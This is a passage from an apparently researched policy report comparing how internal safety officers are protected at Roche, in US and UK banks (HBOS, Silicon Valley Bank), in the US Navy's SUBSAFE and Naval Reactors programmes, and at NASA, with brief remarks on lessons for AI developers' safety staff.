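EU law at the time made the qualified person responsible for a system that collected every suspected side effect reported to the company's staff or sales representatives. An insurance helpline in another country, run partly by a contractor, was probably easy to overlook. But the company also had to audit its system, and good auditors would have asked where patients and doctors were in contact with the company or people working for it.

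Outsiders cannot tell whether De Veene or the auditors ever asked that question, or whether a manager turned them down. The European Medicines Agency later explained in *Infringement procedure against Roche* that everything in the EU's case file is confidential. Nothing in the public account suggests that anyone overrode them. As at Davis-Besse, the people responsible for checking seem not to have known what they needed to know. But a routine inspection found the problem at Roche, whereas the NRC had missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse for years.

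Problems remained after the inspection. In 2013 Genentech discovered about 1.2 million more records from Access Solutions that might contain safety information. Inspectors returned that autumn, first to Britain and then to Genentech in the United States, and again made two critical findings. The MHRA told the EMA that Roche had cooperated fully but had not been fully diligent in making the corrections it had promised. By then Roche had known about the original problem for well over a year and the EMA was already investigating whether it should be fined, yet even this large company still found it hard to work out what its own contractors knew.

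### Five years without a fine

The EMA opened the infringement procedure, the formal process that can lead to a fine, in October 2012. It covered 19 medicines and was the first case under the Penalties Regulation. European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine* put the maximum penalty at US$685 million, which would imply annual EU sales of about $13.7 billion.

The procedure was slow. The EMA had no inspectors, so it borrowed an official from the MHRA to help prepare its report. The report was finished in April 2014, but in July 2015 the Commission sent the file back for further investigation, and the EMA delivered an updated report in July 2016. In December 2017 the Commission closed the case without imposing a penalty or issuing a statement of objections, the document that sets out formal allegations.

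Taylor (2017), in *European Regulatory Roundup*, quoted the Commission's reasons. Roche had "fully and explicitly recognized" the findings and corrected the faults, and the missing information had not changed the balance of benefits and risks for any of the medicines. The EMA's safety committee had already reached a similar view in 2013. The regulation requires the Commission to consider how far a company has cooperated. Rewarding a company for putting things right also makes sense, since others may then be more willing to admit their mistakes.

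But the experts found that patients were safe only after looking at the data. While the reports were unread in the American programme, nobody at Roche could have known that they were harmless. If the penalty depends on what the reports show, a company that risks leaving them unread will usually escape punishment. Other companies could reasonably conclude from the first case that S, the size of the punishment in the earlier inequality, was much smaller in practice than 5% of turnover.

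Roche did face other consequences, including two inspections, unwelcome headlines about thousands of deaths, and the work of going through the old reports and then the newly discovered records. But it kept its licences, and the MHRA told the EMA in October 2013 that it had not suspended any Roche medicine. A patient taking a cancer drug may have no good substitute, whereas an electricity company can buy power elsewhere while a reactor is shut. Suspending a medicine, the regulator's most powerful sanction, would therefore have hurt patients, and the company presumably knew this.

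The threat of a fine also affected how openly the company dealt with its inspectors. Roche went to court because the MHRA had passed the results of the second inspection to the EMA for use in the penalty case. It argued that the inspectors had not properly explained that the results could be used this way and that, if they had, it could have taken legal advice and used its right to silence. The inspectors had mentioned the penalty case at the opening meetings, although Roche's head of inspections thought they did so almost as an aside. The Court of Appeal ruled in December 2015 that the MHRA had acted lawfully (Monckton Chambers, *Medicines Regulator’s Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal*, 2015).

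Stronger sanctions can discourage safety officers from sharing information with inspectors. An officer who expects an inspector to help fix a problem may volunteer information. But if the same inspector is gathering evidence for a fine, the company's lawyers will want to decide what the officer says. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, avoids this problem by keeping its reports confidential.

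### The American system without a named officer

American companies have similar reporting duties. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires them to have written procedures for handling reports and to report to it any side effect that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days. The agency inspects companies for compliance and can withdraw its approval of a drug if the company fails to report. But no American statute requires a company to appoint an equivalent of the European qualified person. Large companies employ heads of drug safety anyway, and management decides how much authority they have.

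American law can instead hold senior executives responsible. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court confirmed that executives who had the power to prevent a breach of the food and drug law can be criminally liable for it even if they didn't know about it. Prosecutors seldom charge executives this way, but the rule puts the people who set the safety officer's budget at legal risk. Prosecutors also pursue companies. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to several offences, including failing to give the FDA certain safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia between 2001 and 2007. Such prosecutions usually conclude years after the failures, as this one did.

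The American regulator can inspect and punish drug companies without a legally protected officer inside them. Lawmakers who want AI developers to name responsible safety staff would especially benefit from knowing whether the European officer adds anything. The officer may help, because a named person gives inspectors somebody who has to answer their questions and gives junior staff an obvious place to take a worry. But colleagues may come to treat safety as the officer's problem, and the officer may take the blame for a system that management never funded properly.

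Comparing violation counts in Europe and the United States would not settle the question, because the reporting rules differ. The FDA's guidance treats information from patient support programmes much like information from a study, so the company has to send a rapid report only if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. A large share of the deaths that Access Solutions recorded might not have met that test. Inspectors also choose companies partly by risk, so a high rate of bad findings may only mean that they correctly identified the riskier companies.

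Roche's failure shows that having an officer is not enough, but not how many other failures such officers have prevented. When an officer persuades a sales director to submit an awkward report, the regulator does not learn that there was an argument. Better evidence would come from companies' own records of such disputes, or from what changed when a country first required the post. Even then, the effect would be hard to isolate, because the largest drug companies sell in both Europe and the United States and often run one safety system worldwide. If a European officer improves that system, American patients benefit too, and the difference between European and American results shrinks.

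## Risk functions in banks before and after the law required them

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American and British banks had regulators, but each bank largely decided how senior its risk staff were, what they earned and who could dismiss them. After the crisis, Congress and the regulators required large American banks to have a chief risk officer. The earlier period therefore gives some idea of how independence works when a company grants it by choice. It does not show what happens with no regulator at all, since examiners already visited these banks and the government insured their deposits.

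### What a chief risk officer does

A bank's chief risk officer leads the staff who estimate how much the bank could lose and challenge the people who lend and trade. Banks often describe their controls as three lines of defence. The first line is the business units that take risks and are responsible for those risks. The second is the chief risk officer's department, which should be independent of those units. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two for the board.

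In practice the risk department sets limits, such as a cap on loans to property developers, and tells the board when somebody exceeds them. It may be able to refuse a single large loan, but it can seldom stop a strategy, because the chief executive and the board decide how fast the bank should grow. The risk officer has the hardest time winning arguments in good years, when a cautious forecast may look wrong for a long time before it proves right and the bank's lending staff can point to their profits.

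### Risk functions that banks chose for themselves

The best-known study of these choices appeared in the Journal of Finance in 2013. For an early version, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected information by hand on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks) organised their risk functions. They used this information to build a Risk Management Index, which measures the function's strength and independence.

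The published index combines six facts about each company. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with banking experience and whether it met more often than was typical. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, turns the six into one score, giving more weight to features that tend to occur together. The pay ratio is probably the most revealing, since giving someone a title costs a bank little.

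Ellul and Yerramilli measured each company's tail risk, which is the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days. Companies with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk during it. They also had fewer loans on which borrowers had stopped paying, and better profits and share returns. In the 2012 version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli extended the comparison to the years 1995 to 2010 and found that a stronger risk function in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

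A cautious board might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless loans, so the officer could be a result of the bank's caution rather than its cause. The study partly addresses this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as a long tradition of prudence. The 2010 version also reports that the result holds under a method that allows for earlier risk-taking to influence later controls. Neither step can rule out the possibility that a board became more cautious and strengthened its risk function at the same time.

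Even so, the study is evidence against the strongest version of the argument for a regulator. No law required these banks to pay a risk officer well or make the officer an executive, yet some did, and they fared better in the crisis. But the strength of the risk function varied among banks, and those with a weaker one had higher tail risk and more bad loans.

### When risk officers encouraged risk

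A second study seems to contradict the first. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined how 157 large American banks used new derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. Around the turn of the century, regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking, and many banks responded by appointing chief risk officers. Those banks went on to hold more of the new, untested derivatives.

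Pernell, Jung and Dobbin offer two explanations. The first is that the risk officers had their own agenda of earning the highest return for a given amount of risk. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Kim Pernell said that the officers "rebranded themselves" and tried to shrink the safety margins that banks held, on the theory that spare margin did nothing for shareholders. Derivatives helped them bring risk up to the permitted limit. The second explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people to allow themselves a lapse after doing something virtuous. Traders may have become less careful about risk once their bank had appointed someone to oversee it.

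This evidence also leaves the cause uncertain. A bank that planned to expand in derivatives had a good reason to hire an expert first, and moral licensing is hard to observe from outside. But the motive for some of the appointments makes moral licensing plausible. Pernell told the University of Toronto that banks expected a risk officer to reduce the danger of insolvency, or at least to keep executives out of jail.

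The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin asked mainly whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli also asked how much standing the officer had. An officer with a title but little power may reassure people without restraining the bank. But a powerful officer who believes in running close to the limit could make a bank more dangerous.

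### Paul Moore's warnings at HBOS

HBOS shows what could happen to a risk officer who did object. The British bank, formed by the 2001 merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, grew quickly by selling and lending more than its rivals. Paul Moore ran its group regulatory risk department, which checked whether the bank obeyed the regulator's rules. By his account, he told the board in 2004 that the sales culture had outrun the bank's systems and controls and that the bank ought to slow down.

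In November 2004 the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed Moore. HBOS attributed the departure to a reorganisation. Its new group risk director, Jo Dawson, came from the sales side and, according to Moore, had never held a risk role. Moore brought a claim under Britain's whistleblower law. HBOS reportedly paid more than half a million pounds to settle it, a trivial sum for a bank that earned billions a year, and the terms kept him from speaking publicly.

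Moore had also taken his case to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator. HBOS hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, although KPMG was also the bank's auditor and so risked losing a valuable client. KPMG rejected his main claims in 2005, and the FSA accepted its conclusions. Early in 2004 the FSA had warned HBOS that the balance of experience among its senior managers could produce a culture too focused on sales, but by the end of that year it thought the bank was making good progress. Crosby, meanwhile, had joined the FSA's board as a non-executive director. No public evidence shows that he influenced the FSA's handling of the case, but his seat on the board was unlikely to encourage other risk officers to complain.

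The public learnt of the dispute in February 2009, when Moore gave evidence to a parliamentary committee. Lloyds TSB had already taken over HBOS to save it from collapse, and the government eventually put more than £20 billion into the merged group. Crosby, who had become the FSA's deputy chairman, denied the allegations but resigned from that post within days of Moore's evidence.

In April 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of both houses, reached a much harsher verdict than KPMG had. It called HBOS's risk function a "cardinal area of weakness" and said this weakness came from how the function was designed. Successive risk directors lacked experience of the work, had less standing than the heads of the lending divisions, and knew that their next promotion would be to another part of the bank. The commission also judged the FSA's supervision thoroughly inadequate.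 Supervisors had spent much of their effort on HBOS's models for calculating capital, and too little on its loans and its dependence on short-term borrowing.

The verdict vindicates Moore only partly. His job concerned regulatory compliance and how staff sold products to customers, but much of the damage came from corporate loans, on which HBOS lost about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011. A bank that had listened to him might still have made many of those loans. His case is better evidence of how easily a chief executive could remove a senior critic, even when the critic had told the regulator and the regulator already shared some of his concerns. At HBOS, the chance that an outsider would detect an override (q in the earlier inequality) was high, but the punishment that followed (S) was close to zero.

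### What the law required after the crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis, made part of the risk function a legal requirement. Under the act and the rules that followed, listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion also had to designate a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, lists the main conditions for the committee, which had to be separate from other committees, meet at least quarterly and have an independent director as chair. Every member had to understand risk management, and at least one needed expert experience. The Federal Reserve's rule also made the chief risk officer report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. A 2018 law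 raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, went further. It began a programme of "heightened expectations" in 2010 and, according to the OCC (2025), turned these into formal guidelines in 2014. The guidelines, usually called the heightened standards, apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They require a written risk management framework based on the three lines of defence and a statement of how much risk the bank is willing to take.

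The standards give the head of risk unrestricted access to the board and bar executives of the business units from overseeing the risk department. The board or its risk committee must approve the head of risk's appointment, removal and pay, so a chief executive in Crosby's position could not lawfully dismiss that officer without such approval. If a bank falls short, the OCC can demand a corrective plan and enforce it with an order. Britain relies instead on its regulators, who must approve a bank's chief risk officer before that person takes up the post. A stricter regime replaced the earlier system of approvals in 2016.

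Dodd-Frank also created a chance to settle whether risk functions reduce bank risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli could not do. The Cleveland paper compared banks that the law forced to add a risk committee or officer with banks that already had them, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. It found that neither the committee nor the officer affected bank risk. New capital rules and stress tests arrived in the same years, and few banks are close to a threshold, so the paper could have missed a modest effect. But the result fits the earlier evidence that a post achieves little without standing, which is much harder to require by law than the post itself.

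### Eight months without a risk officer at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in California, served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invested in them. Its assets rose from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. More than 94% of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

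SVB had to have a chief risk officer, and the Virginia Bankers Association notes that the 2018 law kept this requirement for banks of its size. But nobody did the job for about eight months. Laura Izurieta stopped doing it in April 2022 and left in October, and her successor, Kim Olson, started in December. Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023) reported that shareholders learnt of the gap from the bank's 2023 proxy statement.

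Izurieta's case seems to differ from Moore's. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) attributes her removal to management's concerns about her experience and qualifications. If so, it was reasonable to replace her, but not to leave the post empty while interest rates were rising. SVB forecast that rates would soon fall, so it removed the hedges that protected it against further rises. According to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*, the bank also hired a consultant that spring whose report rated its deposits as safer than before. A chief risk officer might have challenged both decisions, though SVB's history suggests that executives could have ignored the objections.

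During 2022, SVB's unrealised losses on securities it intended to hold to maturity grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion, almost equal to its equity of $15.5 billion. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold other securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day and had requests for another $100 billion waiting for the day after, when the state regulator closed the bank. The inspector general estimated that the failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

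### Why the supervisors did not act in time

Unlike the regulator of the Davis-Besse reactor, which had missed the failures of the internal reviewers there, SVB's supervisors noticed that the bank's risk function was not doing its job. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the California regulator carried out more than 30 targeted examinations from 2018 onwards, in addition to their regular full reviews. Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review* quotes the findings on governance that they sent the bank in May 2022. The examiners wrote that the risk function "either lacks or has not effectively used its authority and stature", and that the board's committees relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the chief risk officer's performance. Poor risk management also did not reduce executives' bonuses.

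These criticisms were accurate, but SVB could tolerate them. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*. Most such findings require a bank to produce a plan and improve over months or years. They are also confidential by law, so depositors and investors could not see them, and they did not damage SVB's reputation. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, one director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, which suggests that at least part of the board saw the warnings as a normal consequence of success.

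The supervisors were also slow to use their ratings. American examiners grade banks from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, a system called CAMELS. Until August 2022, they rated SVB 2 overall and 1 for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals. They then lowered the overall rating to 3, after a review that had begun in September 2021, but left sensitivity to market risk, which includes interest-rate risk, at 2.

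Part of the delay came from how the Fed divided its work. In 2018 it raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, and SVB stayed with a regional team just as the bank began to outgrow it. The inspector general found that this team had too few examiner hours and too little experience of large, complex banks. The handover to the large-bank team went badly, and the new team filled its posts late.

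The Fed published its own review on 28 April 2023. In the covering letter, Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, wrote that SVB had failed because of "textbook" mismanagement and that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough (Federal Reserve, 2023). The review also blamed the looser rules that followed the 2018 law and a change in supervisory culture. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching conclusions, although no written policy required this. The account deserves some caution because the Fed was judging itself with hindsight, within weeks of the collapse, and Barr was criticising policies he had inherited.

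Others thought that supervisors had focused on the wrong things. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that bank examination had drifted towards management consulting, and that examiners needed to concentrate on basic financial risks rather than simply become tougher. The Virginia Bankers Association doubted that the stress tests dropped after 2018 would have caught SVB's problem. The Federal Reserve OIG's findings partly support this view. It found that the large-bank examiners had tended to focus on risk-management processes and had not looked closely enough at how rising rates affected the bank's securities.

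Both explanations are probably correct. Examiners would have had a stronger argument for acting if they had calculated the losses, and would have needed less of one if they had felt free to act. As at HBOS, outsiders knew that the risk function was weak, but management faced almost no consequences for this until the bank collapsed.

### The loosening of supervision since 2025

American regulators have since moved towards the witness's view. On 23 December 2025 the OCC proposed to raise the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. That would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). Several of these banks belong to the same groups, and the number of covered organisations would fall from 31 to 5, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*. The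 OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that it considers highly complex or unusually risky.

The OCC described the standards as extremely prescriptive and argued that their burden is justified only for the largest banks. This is a reasonable point, since a detailed framework can keep a risk department busy with documents when it should be reviewing loans. According to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*, the agency still expects the banks it would exempt to maintain sound risk governance. But unless another rule applied, those banks could lawfully stop requiring the board's approval to remove the head of risk.

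Comments closed on 2 March 2026, and the proposal still seems to be pending. The OCC (2026) listed no final version among its bulletins up to 13 November, and Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026) do not include one in their 27 November round-up in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*. The $50 billion threshold therefore appears to remain in force. Other changes have gone through, including the OCC's decision at the end of March to rescind guidelines that required banks with at least $100 billion in assets to plan for recovery from severe stress. Jonathan Gould, the agency's head, said that such planning did little to help banks through stress and distracted them from running a sound institution (*OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

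A rule that took effect on 2 November 2026 matters more for risk officers. It limits when examiners from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) may issue formal findings called matters requiring attention. Apart from violations of law, they may do so only for imprudent conduct that has caused material financial harm, could reasonably be expected to cause it, or threatens the deposit insurance fund. Lesser weaknesses become "supervisory observations", which a bank need not correct or show to its board, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, says the rule moves more of the responsibility for managing risk to the banks.

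The OCC and FDIC define harm by its effect on capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. These are all the CAMELS categories except management, according to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026). At SVB in August 2022, management was the only category that examiners rated worse than 2, so it was the only one in which they had recognised serious trouble. The Fed supervised SVB, so this rule would not have applied there. At a similar bank under the OCC, an examiner who thought the risk function too weak would now have to show how that weakness could cause a material loss. A good examiner might be able to do this, but the regulator would give little weight to a risk officer's complaint of being ignored until someone could connect it to a probable loss. By then, the officer may have trouble getting the figures.

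If the OCC adopts its $700 billion threshold, about 30 banks will again decide for themselves how far to protect their heads of risk. Researchers could then repeat Ellul and Yerramilli's study to see which banks keep the board's control over the risk head's dismissal and pay, and whether those banks take less risk in the next boom.

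## Safety authorities in the US Navy and NASA

Government examiners visited even the banks that designed their own risk functions. The US Navy comes closer to a test of whether internal safety staff can stay independent without a regulator. No outside agency licenses its submarines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no authority over their reactors. Yet the Navy has never lost a submarine that its own safety programme had certified. NASA, another government agency that checks its own work, lost two space shuttles and 14 astronauts, and in 2026 it published an unflattering account of how managers had treated dissent during a more recent flight. Because the two agencies have a lot in common, comparing them helps show what protected the Navy's safety staff.

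### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who set the technical requirements of the safety programme that followed, gave Congress the Navy's account in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). The exact cause is unknown, but the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks so the submarine could surface.

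The Navy had had some warning. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested only 145 of them with ultrasound, because the tests were not supposed to delay the ship. About 14% of those fell below standard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 did, but the ship sailed anyway.

Within two months the Navy set up SUBSAFE to keep water out of its submarines and to get a submarine back to the surface if water gets in. The programme is deliberately narrow, and other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors. This narrowness lets SUBSAFE express most of its requirements as tests that a weld or a valve either passes or fails. A bank's risk officer who has to argue that the bank is growing too fast has no such test to support the argument.

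### How SUBSAFE divides authority

Three separate groups at the Navy's headquarters for ship engineering share control of SUBSAFE. Programme managers build and maintain the submarines and are responsible for cost and schedule. The technical authority, a group of named senior engineers, sets the standards and decides whether to waive them. Programme managers may choose the cheapest or quickest design, but only from those the technical authority has already found acceptable. A safety and quality office runs the SUBSAFE programme and audits everyone's work. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes this arrangement as a separation of powers in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) and presents SUBSAFE as a model of success.

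SUBSAFE also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to sail, so the programme manager has to show that each inspection was done. Certification depends on signed records of each weld, test and inspection, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence. Sullivan explained that if a record is missing, the Navy cannot certify the work, however skilled the people who did it. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, by contrast, engineers had to show that a better inspection was worth $250,000.

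Before a submarine's sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the technical authority and the safety office present. The programme manager, the technical authority and the safety office can each stop the process until the problem is resolved, a power that British nuclear safety committees and most chief risk officers lack. The official who certifies a new submarine is also responsible for buying it, and so has an interest in delivery, but must confirm that the others agree. Designers and senior managers often go along on the trials, which gives them a personal stake in whether the submarine is safe.

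Auditors check each submarine's records and, separately, the working practices of every shipyard, supplier and Navy office involved. These audits can miss falsified records. For about 30 years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, faked strength tests on steel castings for submarines, and the Navy's audits didn't catch it. The deception ended only when a colleague noticed altered test cards in 2017. Nobody died as a result. The foundry's owner, Bradken, paid $10.9 million in 2020 to settle the federal case.

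### What the loss record can show

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE certified. NAVSEA, the command that runs the SUBSAFE programme, later reported that the Navy had still not lost a certified submarine.

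The Navy lost one submarine in the 40 years to 2003. At the old rate it would have lost about 13, but that comparison overstates the improvement under SUBSAFE because the early figures include some primitive boats. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, including Thresher. That rate would have produced about seven losses over 40 years, which is still far more than one. Better materials and designs probably account for some of the improvement, but submarines were also diving deeper and staying down longer.

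SUBSAFE's safety staff could withhold a certificate, but they could not keep an uncertified submarine in port if the Navy's leaders wanted it at sea. Scorpion was at sea because the Navy had postponed its full SUBSAFE refit and let it sail with a depth limit. Sullivan said that the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented, although investigators have never agreed on what sank the submarine.

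The programme also weakened as it succeeded. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full review, which found complacency, a lax attitude to parts of the work and a tendency to treat requirements as goals. The Navy made the safety and quality office independent in September 1985, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger four months later gave the review more urgency. No regulator forced the Navy to do this, which counts in favour of self-policing. But SUBSAFE had already run for 22 years without a loss before its safety office gained its present independence, so the loss record alone cannot show that this independence prevented losses.

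### One organisation that builds and polices

Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, has almost the opposite design. It develops and buys the reactors, trains the crews, and writes and enforces the safety standards. Its then director, Admiral Bowman, defended this arrangement in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (2003). He said that safety was "mainstreamed", so that every engineer and manager was responsible for it, and contrasted this with a segregated department that tries to impose its views on everyone else. He still kept a few full-time safety analysts, partly to check that their colleagues had not started to regard hazards as normal.

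This concentration of power seems risky, because the same admiral wants the reactor to work and decides whether it is safe. The law protects the director's independence from other parts of the government that may want ships sooner or more cheaply. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the organisation in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. When the Navy twice passed him over for promotion in the early 1950s, which would have ended his career, his supporters in Congress forced it to reconsider. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an executive order that preserved the director's powers, and Congress later wrote them into law.

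The director is a four-star admiral with an eight-year term and holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department. The secretaries of the two departments can end the term early only if both agree. Much of the organisation's money, roughly $2 billion a year, comes through a separate line in the Energy Department's budget, so a Navy chief who wanted a more compliant director could not simply cut off its funding. Caputo's proposal to protect AI safety staff by imitating the Federal Reserve similarly relies on a secure post and separate funding.

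Bowman told Congress that his staff brought disagreements directly to him, that he gave minority views the same weight as the consensus and that nobody feared reprisal. He was describing his own organisation, however, and NASA's managers gave their investigators an equally reassuring account that turned out to be wrong. The safety record is better evidence. According to Bowman, nuclear-powered warships had travelled more than 128 million miles since 1953 without a reactor accident. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking much of the detail, but a serious release of radiation would have been hard to hide in the about 150 ports the ships visited. The design relies heavily on choosing a good director, because a poor one could stay for eight years and few people would have the standing to object.

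### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) rejected NASA's claim that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board found that safety staff had accepted serious risks without proper analysis and had stayed silent in meetings where managers expected them to speak. A separate team of engineers tried to assess the damage while Columbia was in orbit. The team had the right expertise, but its role was unclear and it had little direct contact with mission managers.

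NASA's safety offices lacked independence largely because of how they were funded. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office independent of its programmes. NASA set one up at headquarters, but safety offices at the field centres, where most of the work happened, still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check. Government auditors recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA had still not introduced it when Columbia was lost. In 1999 a review team again found the safety staff too dependent, and in 2002 another group proposed giving an independent safety function one of three "keys" needed for any launch.

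NASA had also given up some of its ability to judge safety for itself. A 1996 contract moved responsibility for many safety checks to a private company and removed tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld concluded that NASA's safety programme had lost most of its functions and was still a safety programme mainly in name.

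The Columbia board wanted NASA to set up an independent technical authority. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to decide on waivers, rule on what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly. Board member Stephen Turcotte explained why, in a quote reported by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board expected resistance from inside NASA.

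The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) shows that NASA staff had been studying the Navy's SUBSAFE program since August 2002, so ignorance of the Navy's methods was not the problem. Forty Navy specialists were visiting the Kennedy Space Center to study shuttle safety the week Columbia took off. That May, Naval Reactors held a seminar for 45 senior NASA managers on the decision to launch Challenger.

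### What became of the technical authority

NASA created the new authority in early 2005. The agency's chief engineer held it and, following the Navy's example, delegated it to named engineers responsible for particular systems. *Modeling, analyzing, and engineering safety culture* (2005), by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, describes a risk assessment of the arrangement they carried out for the chief engineer. The arrangement was too new to have a record, so they had to model how it might work.

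NASA's Independent Technical Authority had built up little record by 2006, when Michael Griffin, who had become administrator in April 2005, had replaced it with a looser system. Engineers at the field centres would exercise technical authority under their centre's management, and safety and medical staff would have their own lines of appeal. There was a good argument for the change, since an engineer close to the hardware usually knows more about it than one at headquarters. Programme managers and technical staff still reported up separate chains, which met at the administrator. But the centres depend on the programmes for much of their work, which gives centre managers a reason to keep programme managers happy.

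In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded that the shuttle Discovery was not ready to launch, because they feared that it could shed more foam. Griffin used his authority as NASA administrator to override them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would crowd later flights together. The two officials accepted that the crew could shelter there and did not appeal. NASA disclosed the disagreement before the launch.

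Discovery's safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, but he made the override openly and took responsibility for it. In the earlier inequality, q, the chance that an outsider would learn of the override, was close to one. The agency faced no external penalty, but an accident after such a public disagreement would have been disastrous for Griffin. By contrast, Columbia's managers had not overruled a formal objection, because none had reached them.

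### Dissent over Boeing's Starliner

NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 and turned to companies that would own their spacecraft and sell flights to the agency. In 2014 it gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to carry crews to the space station. Boeing's Starliner flew with astronauts for the first time in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and it could not move forward until the crew and flight controllers got four of them working again. NASA then spent the summer arguing about whether the two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, should return in it.

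NASA published an independent team's investigation of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that the team interviewed 66 people. Some thought that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe. One compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes passages from the investigation that describe a widespread perception that leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme tolerated too much risk and dismissed dissent. Staff elsewhere in NASA felt shut out of important decisions, while the programme's staff felt overwhelmed by outside advice.

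The pressure had built up over years. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. NASA also badly wanted Boeing to succeed so that the agency would not have to depend on SpaceX. The investigators identified this wish as a root cause, along with Boeing's weak engineering and NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, which left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft. As at Roche, the safety staff needed information that their organisation had never arranged to collect.

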